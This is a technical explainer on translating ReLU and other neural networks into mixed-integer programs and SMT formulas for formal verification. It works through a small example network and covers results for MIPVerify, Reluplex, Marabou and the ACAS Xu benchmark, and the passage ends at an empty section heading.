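# Translating neural networks into forms that existing verification tools can solve

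## What does it mean to verify a neural network, and why translate it first?

Verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that the trained network meets a stated condition on every input in a stated set, which is usually infinite. A computer program called a verifier attempts the proof. It takes the network, the set of inputs and the condition, and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown".

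Verifiers usually translate a network into another form before working on it. Good proof tools for programs, optimization problems and control systems existed long before deep learning, and much of neural network verification consists of rewriting networks so that those tools, or similar ones, can take them as input.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A feedforward network is a function made of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers h from the layer before, computes the weighted sums z = Wh + b, and applies an activation function to every entry of z. Training sets the weights in the matrix W and the biases in the vector b. Both are constant after training, so the weighted sums are linear in the unknown h. Each entry of a layer is called a neuron, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

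Two activation functions are common in this field. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two linear cases describe ReLU completely, one on each side of zero, but no finite list of linear cases reproduces the sigmoid, because it is a smooth curve. These functions cause nearly all the difficulty of verification. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) points out that the rest of a network is a conjunction of linear formulas, which standard algorithms handle easily.

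A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons will serve as the running example. The inputs x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, and the network computes:

- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2)
- y = h1 + h2

(Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, use the same first layer for a worked example of their own.) The question is whether y is always at most 2.5. The allowed inputs form a square, and its two diagonals are the lines z1 = 0 and z2 = 0. They cut the square into four triangles, one for each combination of signs:

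| Signs | Triangle | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | right | 2·x1 | 2, along the whole edge x1 = 1 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | top | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | bottom | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | left | 0 | 0 |

Inside each triangle, y is a linear function, so it reaches its maximum at a corner. Checking the corners therefore covers all of the infinitely many inputs. The true range of y is 0 to 2, so the condition holds by a margin of 0.5.

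That margin is useful because each hidden neuron can reach 2 on its own, h1 at the corner (1, 1) and h2 at the corner (1, −1). A method that bounded the two neurons separately and added the results would get 4, so it could not confirm a limit of 2.5. To confirm it, a method must keep some record of the inputs the neurons share.

Both neurons here are unstable, meaning their inputs z1 and z2 can be positive or negative over the allowed square. Two unstable neurons give four sign cases, and each additional one can double the number, so 300 can give about 2 × 10^90. Some cases may contain no allowed inputs, and a good solver skips most of the rest. But verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network is unlikely to exist.

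### Queries and answers

A query consists of a network f, a set of allowed inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. A counterexample is an allowed input on which the output breaks the condition. The query is generally posed to a solver as a search for a counterexample. In the running example, the solver looks for a point in the square with y > 2.5. If it shows that no such point exists, the original condition holds.

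Verification therefore answers yes-or-no questions, but an engineer sometimes wants more, such as the maximum of y (here 2) rather than confirmation that y stays below 2.5. In *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020) describe finding the maximum by repeating the query with different limits. Here a limit of 1.25 fails, 1.875 fails, 2.1875 holds, and further halving closes in on 2. They call this approach naive because the successive runs take a lot of computation and repeat much of the same work, so they build the search for the maximum into the verifier instead.

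The best-known condition for classifiers is local robustness, which requires that every input within a given distance of a given example receives the same predicted class as that example. The distance is commonly the largest change to any single input value, so each pixel in an image may change by at most a fixed amount ε. The condition covers inputs that appear in no data set. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that a network therefore cannot learn it from data alone, so someone has to write it down.

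A verifier is sound if every "holds" it gives is true. It is complete if it answers "holds" whenever the condition is true, given enough time. Neither property is much use alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "holds" is complete. Usage varies; Strong and colleagues, for example, call an algorithm complete when every violation it reports is real. A "violated" answer normally comes with a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. A "holds" answer usually has no such easy check, so trusting it depends on the verifier being sound.

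### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. That size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so its developers explored replacing the table with neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested a new verifier on these prototypes, and Cordeiro and colleagues call the resulting benchmark the oldest in neural network verification.

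There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total. The five inputs are the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

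Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The third covers an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. It applies when the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the intruder's position is within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, its heading is at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite), and the speeds are at least 980 and 960 feet per second. "Clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score anywhere in that region. They proved this for all 42 networks they tried, in about eight hours of computing. On the eighth property, their verifier found a counterexample, an input on which one network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy.

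The yearly verification competition still uses these networks. It checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries, each with a 116-second limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools answered every query, with the property holding in 139 and failing in 47. With about 13,000 parameters per network, ACAS Xu has become an entry-level test.

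### Why testing cannot replace a proof

Before the networks were introduced, certification work on the collision-avoidance logic included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues judged this insufficient for a network, because its inputs vary continuously and it can misbehave anywhere between the tested points. A rough calculation supports them. Each encounter passes through many inputs, but even if the simulations covered 150 million inputs in total, a regular grid of that many points in five dimensions would have only about 43 values per dimension.

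Testing is difficult even in two dimensions. Lowering the limit in the running example to 1.99 makes the condition false, but the inputs that violate it fill only a thin strip along the edge x1 = 1, about 0.25 percent of the square. A hundred inputs drawn at random would all pass about 78 percent of the time. Testing every input is impractical too, even though computers store only finitely many numbers. The common 32-bit format has roughly two billion values between −1 and 1, so there are more than 4 × 10^18 possible pairs.

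Directed search does much better than random sampling. The usual method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly nudges an input in the direction that makes the output worse, while keeping it inside the allowed set. SuperSimple, an entrant in the 2026 competition, uses only this method to find violations. It found 38 of the 47 on ACAS Xu. On SoundnessBench, a set of queries with counterexamples planted to evade this kind of search, it found none, while the verifier α,β-CROWN found 45. The SoundnessBench result is weak evidence of how often search fails on ordinary networks, because those counterexamples were planted, but SuperSimple also missed nine violations on ACAS Xu that were not planted to evade it.

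Search is still useful in verification because a single counterexample settles a query, and several of the competing tools look for one before they attempt a proof. But a failed search does not prove that no counterexample exists. SobolBox, another entrant, samples inputs, improves the most extreme ones by optimization, and answers "holds" if the outputs it has seen stay within the limit. The true range of outputs can be wider than the range it has seen, so the tool's developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

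### Why researchers borrowed solvers

The established techniques for proving programs correct did not suit neural networks. Such proofs tend to follow a program's structure, through branches, loops and variables that mean something to the person who wrote them. A network's code is a short routine of multiplications and additions, and its behavior depends on thousands or millions of weights that nobody can interpret. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), researchers translated the problem for existing solvers because traditional verification often could not work on networks directly. Those solvers were well suited to the linear part of a network. The simplex method, the standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, dates from the 1940s and had decades of engineering behind it.

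Five forms have served as targets.

- A mixed-integer linear program describes the network by linear equations and inequalities in which some variables may take only whole-number values, such as a 0-or-1 switch for each ReLU.
- A logical formula joins linear conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and a satisfiability solver looks for values that make the whole formula true.
- A hybrid automaton combines continuous motion with jumps between discrete modes, which suits a closed loop, where a network controls a physical system whose next state becomes the network's next input.
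- A system of polynomial equations and inequalities lets variables multiply one another, so that an equation can express the choice between the two cases of a ReLU.
- A computation on abstract sets pushes a whole region of inputs through the network at once, as boxes or other simple shapes that contain every value the neurons can take.

Translation let existing solvers take neural networks as input, but the resulting problems were still hard to solve. Katz and colleagues gave five general-purpose solvers eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Among the satisfiability solvers, CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. The optimization solver Gurobi solved three. It was quick on the queries it could solve without splitting the problem into cases, and ran out of time on the rest. Katz and colleagues' own solver, which they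 had adapted to ReLU, solved all eight.

### Four tests for a translation

How much an answer is worth depends on the route by which it came, and four questions bring out the differences.

An exact translation has the same input-output behaviour as the network over the real numbers, so a result of "holds" or "violated" also applies to the network. Some translations instead produce an over-approximation, which contains every behaviour of the network and possibly others. In the running example, an over-approximation that allowed y to reach 2.4 would still prove the limit of 2.5. If it allowed y to reach 3, it would suggest a violation that no input produces, and the result should be reported as "unknown". A translation that omits some of the network's behaviours is worse, because then even "holds" proves nothing. Even an exact translation only matches the network as computed with infinite precision,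 whereas the deployed network rounds its arithmetic and can give different outputs.

The target form limits which activation functions and properties a translation can express. Linear forms capture ReLU exactly but the sigmoid only approximately. Global robustness concerns all pairs of nearby inputs instead of the neighbourhood of one example. Checking it requires two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of neurons, and Katz and colleagues could prove it only for small networks. Ladner and colleagues describe a power-grid benchmark whose requirement involves sines and cosines. The competition's original query format could not express these, so the benchmark's makers built the formulas into the network itself.

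Even when a translation is exact, the solver may handle it inexactly, because many solvers calculate with rounded numbers for speed. Katz and colleagues used rounded numbers because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error at intervals and reset the calculation when the error grew too large. They stated that this raised confidence in the results but did not guarantee soundness.

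The number of neurons alone is a poor guide to how long verification takes. Katz and colleagues checked local robustness around five inputs of a single ACAS Xu network. For one of these inputs, the proof took 6 seconds when every coordinate could move by up to 0.01, and 14,560 seconds, just over four hours, when it could move by up to 0.1. Over a small region, the inputs to most ReLUs keep one sign, so those ReLUs act as linear functions. Widening the region makes more ReLUs unstable, meaning their inputs can take either sign, and unstable ReLUs can force a solver to split the problem.

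## How does a ReLU network become a mixed-integer linear program?

Solving a linear program means finding the largest or smallest value of a linear function whose variables must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. In a mixed-integer linear program, some of the variables must be whole numbers. The weighted sums and input limits of a ReLU network are already linear, so only the ReLUs need translating.

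### Encoding one ReLU

Let z be the input of a ReLU and h = max(0, z) its output. Let l and u be numbers such that z always lies between them, with l negative and u positive. The encoding adds a binary variable a, which can be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

Each value of a selects one of the two linear cases of the ReLU.

If a = 0, the inequality h ≤ u·a becomes h ≤ 0. Since h ≥ 0, h must be 0, and h ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. The remaining inequality, h ≤ z − l, holds because h = 0 and z ≥ l.

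If a = 1, the inequality h ≤ z − l(1 − a) becomes h ≤ z. Since h ≥ z also holds, h must equal z, and h ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. The remaining constraint, h ≤ u, already holds because z ≤ u.

At z = 0 both values of a are possible, and both give h = 0. The four inequalities therefore allow exactly the pairs (z, h) that the ReLU produces. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves this equivalence and extends it to a whole network by applying it to each neuron in turn.

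The bounds have to be finite because they appear in the inequalities as constants. When a = 1, u·a must be large enough not to restrict h. This technique is called a big-M encoding because M conventionally stands for a suitably large constant. The bounds also have to be true. In the running example, z1 and z2 both range from −2 to 2. If someone entered u = 0.75 for both neurons, the program would exclude every input with z1 or z2 above 0.75. Its maximum for y would then be 1.5 instead of 2, so it would appear to prove false limits such as y ≤ 1.8.

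With the correct bounds, the running example becomes this program, which has two binary variables. Maximize y = h1 + h2, subject to:

- −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ z1, h1 ≤ 2·a1 and h1 ≤ z1 + 2(1 − a1)
- h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ z2, h2 ≤ 2·a2 and h2 ≤ z2 + 2(1 − a2)
- a1 and a2 are each 0 or 1

If the maximum is at most 2.5, the condition holds. To check local robustness in the same way, the solver maximizes the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one. If the maximum is negative, no allowed change to the input produces that wrong class.

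Only unstable neurons need binary variables. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU never changes its input, so h = z replaces all four inequalities. If u ≤ 0, h = 0 replaces them.

### Relaxing, bounding and branching

A solver begins by dropping the whole-number condition, so that each a can be any number from 0 to 1. This gives an ordinary linear program, which is much easier to solve. The new program, called a relaxation, allows every solution of the original program and some others, so its maximum can be too high but never too low.

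The effect on a single ReLU is easy to work out. For a given z, the output h can exceed neither u·a nor z − l(1 − a). Raising a loosens the first of these limits and tightens the other, so h can be largest where the two are equal, at a = (z − l)/(u − l). The relaxation therefore allows any h that satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of h against z, these lines enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU runs along the two lower edges. This triangle, called the "triangle relaxation", is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU between l and u. Many verifiers use it without a mixed-integer solver.

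In the running example, the upper edge is h ≤ 1 + z/2 for both neurons. Adding the two inequalities gives y ≤ 2 + (z1 + z2)/2 = 2 + x1, so the relaxation proves y ≤ 3. It reaches 3 at x = (1, 0), for example, where z1 = z2 = 1, h1 = h2 = 1.5 and a1 = a2 = 0.75. The real network has h1 = h2 = 1 there, so y = 2. The bound of 3 is tighter than the 4 obtained by treating the neurons separately, because the relaxation keeps the equations that tie both neurons to x1 and x2. However, a bound of 3 is still too weak to prove the limit of 2.5.

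The solver now knows that the maximum lies between 2, which a real input achieves, and 3. To narrow the gap it picks a binary variable with a fractional value, creates one subproblem with that variable fixed at 0 and another with it fixed at 1, and solves the relaxation of each. This is branch and bound:

| Fixed variables | Upper bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | split on a1 |
| a1 = 0 | 2 | finished |
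| a1 = 1 | 3, at x = (1, 1) with a2 = 0.5 | split on a2 |
| a1 = 1, a2 = 0 | 2 | finished |
| a1 = 1, a2 = 1 | 2 | finished |

No remaining subproblem allows more than 2, so 2 is the exact maximum. The row a1 = 0 covers two of the four triangles of the input square, and the solver did not have to separate them because the bound for the pair was already low enough. On large networks, nearly all the reduction in work compared with checking every case comes from good bounds that rule out subproblems before the solver splits them further.

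Loose bounds eliminate those savings. If the program used l = −10 and u = 10, which are valid but loose, the encoding would remain exact and the final answer would still be 2. But the first relaxation would give 11, and the subproblem a1 = 0 would give 6, so the solver would have to split that subproblem too and solve seven linear programs instead of five. This difference hardly matters with two neurons, but with hundreds, each subproblem that stays open can lead to an enormous number of further ones.

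Commercial solvers add much more to this basic scheme, including simplifying the problem before the search starts and using quick heuristics to find good solutions. Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that the best mixed-integer solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware combined. Writing a network in this form lets verifiers use these improvements.

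### MIPVerify

Several groups had encoded ReLU networks this way by 2017. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) showed what the approach could achieve with MIPVerify, a verifier built around the commercial solver Gurobi. Most of MIPVerify's advantage came from tighter bounds l and u.

Interval arithmetic bounds a neuron's input by combining the extreme values of the previous layer's neurons as if they were independent. It takes almost no time and is exact for the first layer. Solving the linear relaxation takes longer but gives tighter bounds. Solving the full mixed-integer program gives the tightest bounds, but the time it takes can grow exponentially. For h1 + h2 in the running example, the three methods give upper bounds of 4, 3 and 2.

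MIPVerify first bounds each neuron's input with interval arithmetic, then uses the linear relaxation only if those bounds leave the input's sign undecided. Tjeng and colleagues call this progressive bounds tightening. Suppose a third neuron's input is h1 + h2 − 3.5. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.5, so the neuron looks unstable. The linear relaxation gives an upper bound of −0.5, which proves that the neuron always outputs 0 and therefore needs no binary variable.

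Removing each design choice in turn showed how much it sped up the verifier. The test network classified handwritten digits from MNIST and had 4,804 ReLUs. Each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.1. With all the design choices in place, the verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. Using the linear relaxation from the start raised this to 7.8 seconds. Computing the bounds for all possible images, instead of only those near the image being verified, raised it to 58 seconds, plus an hour of preparation. The largest slowdown, to an average of more than 4,500 seconds, came from replacing l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, as three earlier verifiers had done. These wider bounds enlarge the triangle in the linear relaxation. For a neuron whose input ranges from −1 to 9, using bounds of −9 and 9 increases the triangle's area from 4.5 to 40.5.

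The main result was the first exact measurement of an MNIST classifier's adversarial error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies either as they stand or after some allowed change. For this network it was 4.38 percent. Projected gradient descent had found failures for 4.11 percent of the images, and the best earlier proof method could only show that the true figure was at most 5.82 percent. The gap between search and proof widened with the size of the allowed changes. On a network trained to withstand changes of 0.4, projected gradient descent found failures for 39 percent of images, while the exact figure was 49 percent. (These figures are exact for the real-number network; rounding can still make a certificate wrong, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) demonstrated with planted backdoors that MIPVerify missed.)

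MIPVerify was also two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that turns a digit into a chosen wrong one. Katz and colleagues, who built Reluplex, had found Gurobi much weaker than their solver on ACAS Xu. The tasks differ, so the results do not conflict, but they suggest that preparing the program well matters as much as the choice of solver. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced Gurobi with GLPK, a free alternative, the average time on the digit network rose from 3.5 to 36 seconds and almost 4 percent of the images remained undecided.

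The largest network they tested had 107,496 ReLUs, far more than any complete verifier had handled before. Their measurements show how little that total reveals:

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, trained to be easy to certify | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Digits, same layout, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Digits, one hidden layer | 500 | 298 | 312 s |
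| Color photographs (CIFAR-10), residual network | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s |

The 500-ReLU network was the slowest, and the verifier reached its 20-minute limit on 16 percent of the images. The residual network was easier to verify despite its size because its designers had trained it for certification, and about 98 percent of its neurons were stable around a typical image. That training also made the network less accurate, and it misclassified 73 percent of the unaltered test images. The record for size is therefore weak evidence that the verifier can handle networks of that size that people would want to use.

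### Cutting planes

Tight values of l and u do not remove all the slack. The triangle is the best convex description of a ReLU based only on the range of its input z. But z is a weighted sum of other variables, each with its own limits, and the triangle does not depend on which combination of them produced a given z.

In the running example, the relaxation allows h1 = 1.5 at x = (1, 0), where the true value is 1. Since x1 is at most 1, z1 = x1 + x2 is at most 1 + x2. Because 1 + x2 is also never negative, h1 = max(z1, 0) ≤ 1 + x2 for every allowed input. The same reasoning gives h2 ≤ 1 − x2, and adding the two inequalities gives y ≤ 2. With these two constraints added, the first linear program yields the exact maximum, and the solver doesn't need to branch.

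A cutting plane, or cut, is an inequality that every real behavior of the network satisfies but that excludes some of the false solutions the relaxation allows. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) derives all the cuts needed, along with the original inequalities, to give the tightest possible relaxation of a single ReLU whose inputs lie in a box. The improvement can be large. For a neuron that adds n inputs, each between −1 and 1, the big-M relaxation allows an output of n/2 at some corners of the box where the true output is 0.

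A neuron with n inputs has 2^n such inequalities, one for each subset of its inputs, which is too many to list for a realistic network. The solver instead adds them as needed. After solving the relaxation, it makes a single pass over the neuron's inputs to find the inequality that the solution violates most. It then adds that inequality, solves again, and repeats.

Anderson and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier with 692 ReLUs, using 100 queries with a limit of 30 minutes each. With their cuts, Gurobi took 174 seconds on average. With the big-M encoding and only its own general-purpose cuts, it took 1,233 seconds and failed to finish 79 of the queries. Without any cuts, it finished none. They also tested an encoding that is equally tight for each neuron because it gives every neuron its own copy of its inputs. Gurobi took 890 seconds with this encoding, because the copies make the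 program much larger.

Using the tightest relaxation of each neuron does not give the tightest relaxation of the network, because errors still combine from layer to layer. Cuts reduce branching but rarely eliminate it in larger networks.

### What the linear form cannot express exactly

The method extends to other functions made of linear pieces. Max pooling, which outputs the largest of several values, has an exact encoding with one binary variable per candidate. Curved functions have no exact encoding, so the usual approach is to replace the curve with a chain of straight segments, with one binary variable per segment and the condition that exactly one of these variables equals 1. The formula for the output then contains products of z with these binary variables. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this construction and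 replaces each product with a new variable constrained by big-M inequalities. This replacement is exact because one of the two factors is always 0 or 1.

Eight segments of length 1 approximate the sigmoid between −4 and 4 with an error of at most about 0.012. Sixteen segments reduce the error to about 0.003 but require twice as many binary variables. For a sound answer, the program must allow any output within that margin of error, which makes it an over-approximation.

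Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, combines exponentials with a division. A verifier can leave it out at the end of a classifier because it never changes which class has the highest score. Inside a network, it has to be approximated, as do products of two values that both depend on the input. Such products are not linear, unlike the product of a variable and a fixed weight, and a piecewise approximation of each one needs its own binary variables.

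The property being verified must meet the same restriction. Tjeng and colleagues require the set of inputs to be a union of regions with flat sides, and the condition on the outputs to consist of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". Limits on the largest change to any pixel and on the sum of the absolute changes both fit this description. Minimizing the straight-line distance between two images makes the objective quadratic, which requires a different class of solver.

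ReLU networks need none of these approximations, but the number of binary variables can make the program hard to solve. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, ran Gurobi on the full program for a digit classifier with only 500 ReLUs, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per image. Gurobi proved robustness for 40 percent of the images, at an average of 6,100 seconds each. Attacks had found failures for only about 10 percent, so about half remained undecided.

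### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Few verifiers now rely on a mixed-integer solver to handle a whole network. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, mainly uses its own form of branch and bound, with fast bound propagation on graphics processors instead of linear programs. But its developers state, in the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected, that they still use the mixed-integer encoding for smaller networks and compute l and u with their bound propagation. They have also added cutting planes to their main method. Two other entrants, NeuralSAT and ACT, also list a Gurobi license, which is optional for ACT.

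Liao and colleagues apply the encoding to larger networks by relaxing most of it. They assign binary variables to a few selected neurons and use the triangle relaxation for the rest. They compute bounds for one neuron at a time, layer by layer, so each program stays small. With K binary variables, the solver has to consider at most 2^K cases, however large the network is.

The difficult part is choosing which neurons to make exact. In the running example, restoring the whole-number condition for a1 alone would leave the bound at 3, as the row a1 = 1 of the search table shows. Liao and colleagues solve the linear relaxation once. They then score each neuron by how far its output in that solution is from its true ReLU value, weighted by the neuron's estimated effect on the quantity being bounded. They proved that this score never underestimates the benefit of making a single neuron exact, so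 if a neuron scores 0, making it alone exact would not improve the bound. Their method needed about a sixth as many binary variables as an earlier selection rule to reach the same accuracy.

They run α,β-CROWN briefly first, then apply the partial program to the images it leaves undecided. On six networks chosen to be difficult, α,β-CROWN alone left between 20 and 58 percent of the images undecided with a limit of 2,000 seconds. The combination left 8 to 15 percent undecided and took 46 to 420 seconds per image on average. The largest of the six networks had 16,634 ReLUs and about 2 million parameters.

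The encoding is also used to check properties other than robustness, such as fairness. Vidal and Ferry describe a check, built on the formulation by Tjeng and colleagues, that searches for two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute such as sex and receive different predictions. The check runs when the network makes a decision, and a counterexample can lead the system to change that decision.

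Researchers are still looking for better ways to write the program. *FormuEvo* (2026) uses a language model to search for formulations that solvers can process faster. One of its test problems is finding the smallest input change that makes a ReLU network choose a given wrong class. The standard formulation in that test is the big-M encoding, with a separate bound for each neuron computed by interval arithmetic.

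## How do satisfiability solvers reason about a network?

A satisfiability (SAT) solver works on formulas built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". It either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends the method to formulas containing statements from other parts of mathematics, such as linear inequalities over the real numbers. ReLU networks suit this form because each ReLU is a choice between two linear cases.

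### The running example as a formula

The formula describes a violation of the limit of 2.5, so all of these statements have to be true at once:

- −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- (z1 ≥ 0 and h1 = z1) or (z1 ≤ 0 and h1 = 0)
- (z2 ≥ 0 and h2 = z2) or (z2 ≤ 0 and h2 = 0)
- y = h1 + h2 and y > 2.5

If the formula is satisfiable, the solver's values for x1 and x2 are a counterexample. If it is unsatisfiable, the property holds. The two "or" statements replace the binary variables in the mixed-integer program and need no bounds l and u, so the formula is exact even when the inputs have no limits.

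An SMT solver divides the work between two programs. A SAT solver represents each ReLU only as a true-or-false variable, active (z ≥ 0) or inactive (z ≤ 0), and assigns values to these variables. A theory solver then uses a linear arithmetic procedure, usually the simplex method, to check whether the linear constraints implied by those values can all hold together. The standard way to combine the two is DPLL(T). DPLL stands for Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who developed the underlying search procedure in the early 1960s, and T stands for "theory".

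A general-purpose solver has no information about h2 until it has chosen a case for the second neuron, so it would have to refute all four combinations of cases. A solver built for networks can also use a relaxation of each undecided ReLU, such as the triangle relaxation. Three refutations are then enough:

| Choices so far | Limit on y | Can y exceed 2.5? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | possibly, so split on z1 |
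| z1 ≤ 0 | y = h2 ≤ 2 | no |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 3 | possibly, so split on z2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | y = 2·x1 ≤ 2 | no |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | y = z1 ≤ 2 | no |

Branch and bound produced the same cases, but a modern SAT solver also records the reason for each contradiction. After refuting z1 ≤ 0, it adds the statement "neuron 1 is active" to the formula, and z1 ≥ 0 becomes a known fact instead of a guess. With two neurons this saves no work, but in a large search one recorded statement can rule out many later cases.

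### Reluplex

The earliest attempt that Katz and colleagues describe is Pulina and Tacchella's, published in 2010. They replaced each sigmoid activation in a network with a chain of straight segments and gave the result to existing SMT solvers. When a solver returned a counterexample that did not hold for the real network, they refined the approximation and tried again. The method handled networks with at most 20 hidden neurons.

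ReLU networks can be encoded without approximation, but writing each ReLU as an "or" statement gives the SAT solver up to 2^n combinations to check for n neurons. Katz and colleagues found this practical only for very small networks. Their alternative, Reluplex, extends the simplex method so that the theory solver can handle the ReLUs.

Simplex keeps a value for every variable. The values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their limits. At each step, the method moves one out-of-range variable back within its limits and adjusts others so that the equations stay true. Reluplex treats ReLUs in the same way. It stores each neuron's input z and output h as separate variables and allows them to temporarily violate h = max(0, z). When it finds a pair that does, it changes one of the two to restore the equality.

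Suppose the query asks whether the running example can reach y ≥ 1.5. One possible run is:

| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | z2 | h1 | h2 | y | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 1.5 |
| Raise y by raising h1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | h1 should equal ReLU(z1) = 0 |
| Raise z1 by raising x2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | x2 is above 1 |
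| Lower x2 and raise x1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | none |

The last row is a real input, (0.5, 1), with its correct output. Reluplex found it without splitting on either neuron.

Repairs alone cannot settle every query. The query y > 2.5, for example, has no solution, and fixing one pair may keep breaking another. Katz and colleagues therefore split on a neuron once its pair had been repaired five times, creating one branch where the neuron's input is at least 0 and another where it is at most 0. As the search proceeds, the equations also yield tighter limits on the variables, which can show that a neuron is stable without a split. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10 percent of the ReLUs often settled the rest.

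This kept the number of splits low. Proving the third ACAS Xu property on 42 networks took 52,080 splits in total, or about 1,240 per network, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. The deepest search Katz and colleagues reported, for the eighth property, had 69 nested splits.

Other properties were harder. The first property limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks after about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on the seventh property, which covers a large region of inputs. The second property requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score in situations similar to those of the first. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. The violations were real, but Katz and colleagues report that this behavior was later judged acceptable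 because the networks strongly favor repeating their previous advisory.

### Marabou

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex and originally repaired one ReLU pair at a time. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version with a new default method, DeepSoI, which adds up how far each ReLU pair is from agreement and tries to reduce the total to zero.

In the running example, the relaxation allows h1 = h2 = 1.25 at x = (1, 0), which gives y = 2.5. Each neuron's true output is 1, so the total disagreement is 0.5. No point with y ≥ 2.5 has a smaller total, because the true y never exceeds 2. DeepSoI searches partly at random, so failing to reach zero does not prove that it is impossible. Marabou therefore still has to split, and it chooses the neuron that appears to have the largest effect on the total.

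Marabou also runs bound propagation whenever the search reaches a new case. It computes bounds layer by layer using the network's structure, which a general-purpose solver would ignore, and returns the tighter bounds to the search. It can recover this structure from a list of constraints, so users do not have to supply the network as a file.

Wu and colleagues compared the new version of Marabou with an early one on 745 queries. The new version was at least ten times faster on 263 of them, and median peak memory use fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. The new version also includes many engineering changes, so the comparison does not show how much DeepSoI contributed. Marabou can also pass the whole problem to Gurobi as a mixed-integer program. Its developers keep this option because each approach does well on some queries where the other is slow.

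Logical formulas can also describe systems that contain more than one network. One team used Marabou to look for infinite loops in a robot's navigation. They joined k copies of the robot's network, so that the state after each step became the input to the next copy, and required the final state to equal the first. Marabou found loops in cases where gradient-based search found none, and the team also observed such loops in the real world. Another team checked whether users of Decima, a network that schedules computing jobs, could get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Marabou proved that users could not do this for most of the job profiles examined, but it found exceptions.

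### Learning from contradictions

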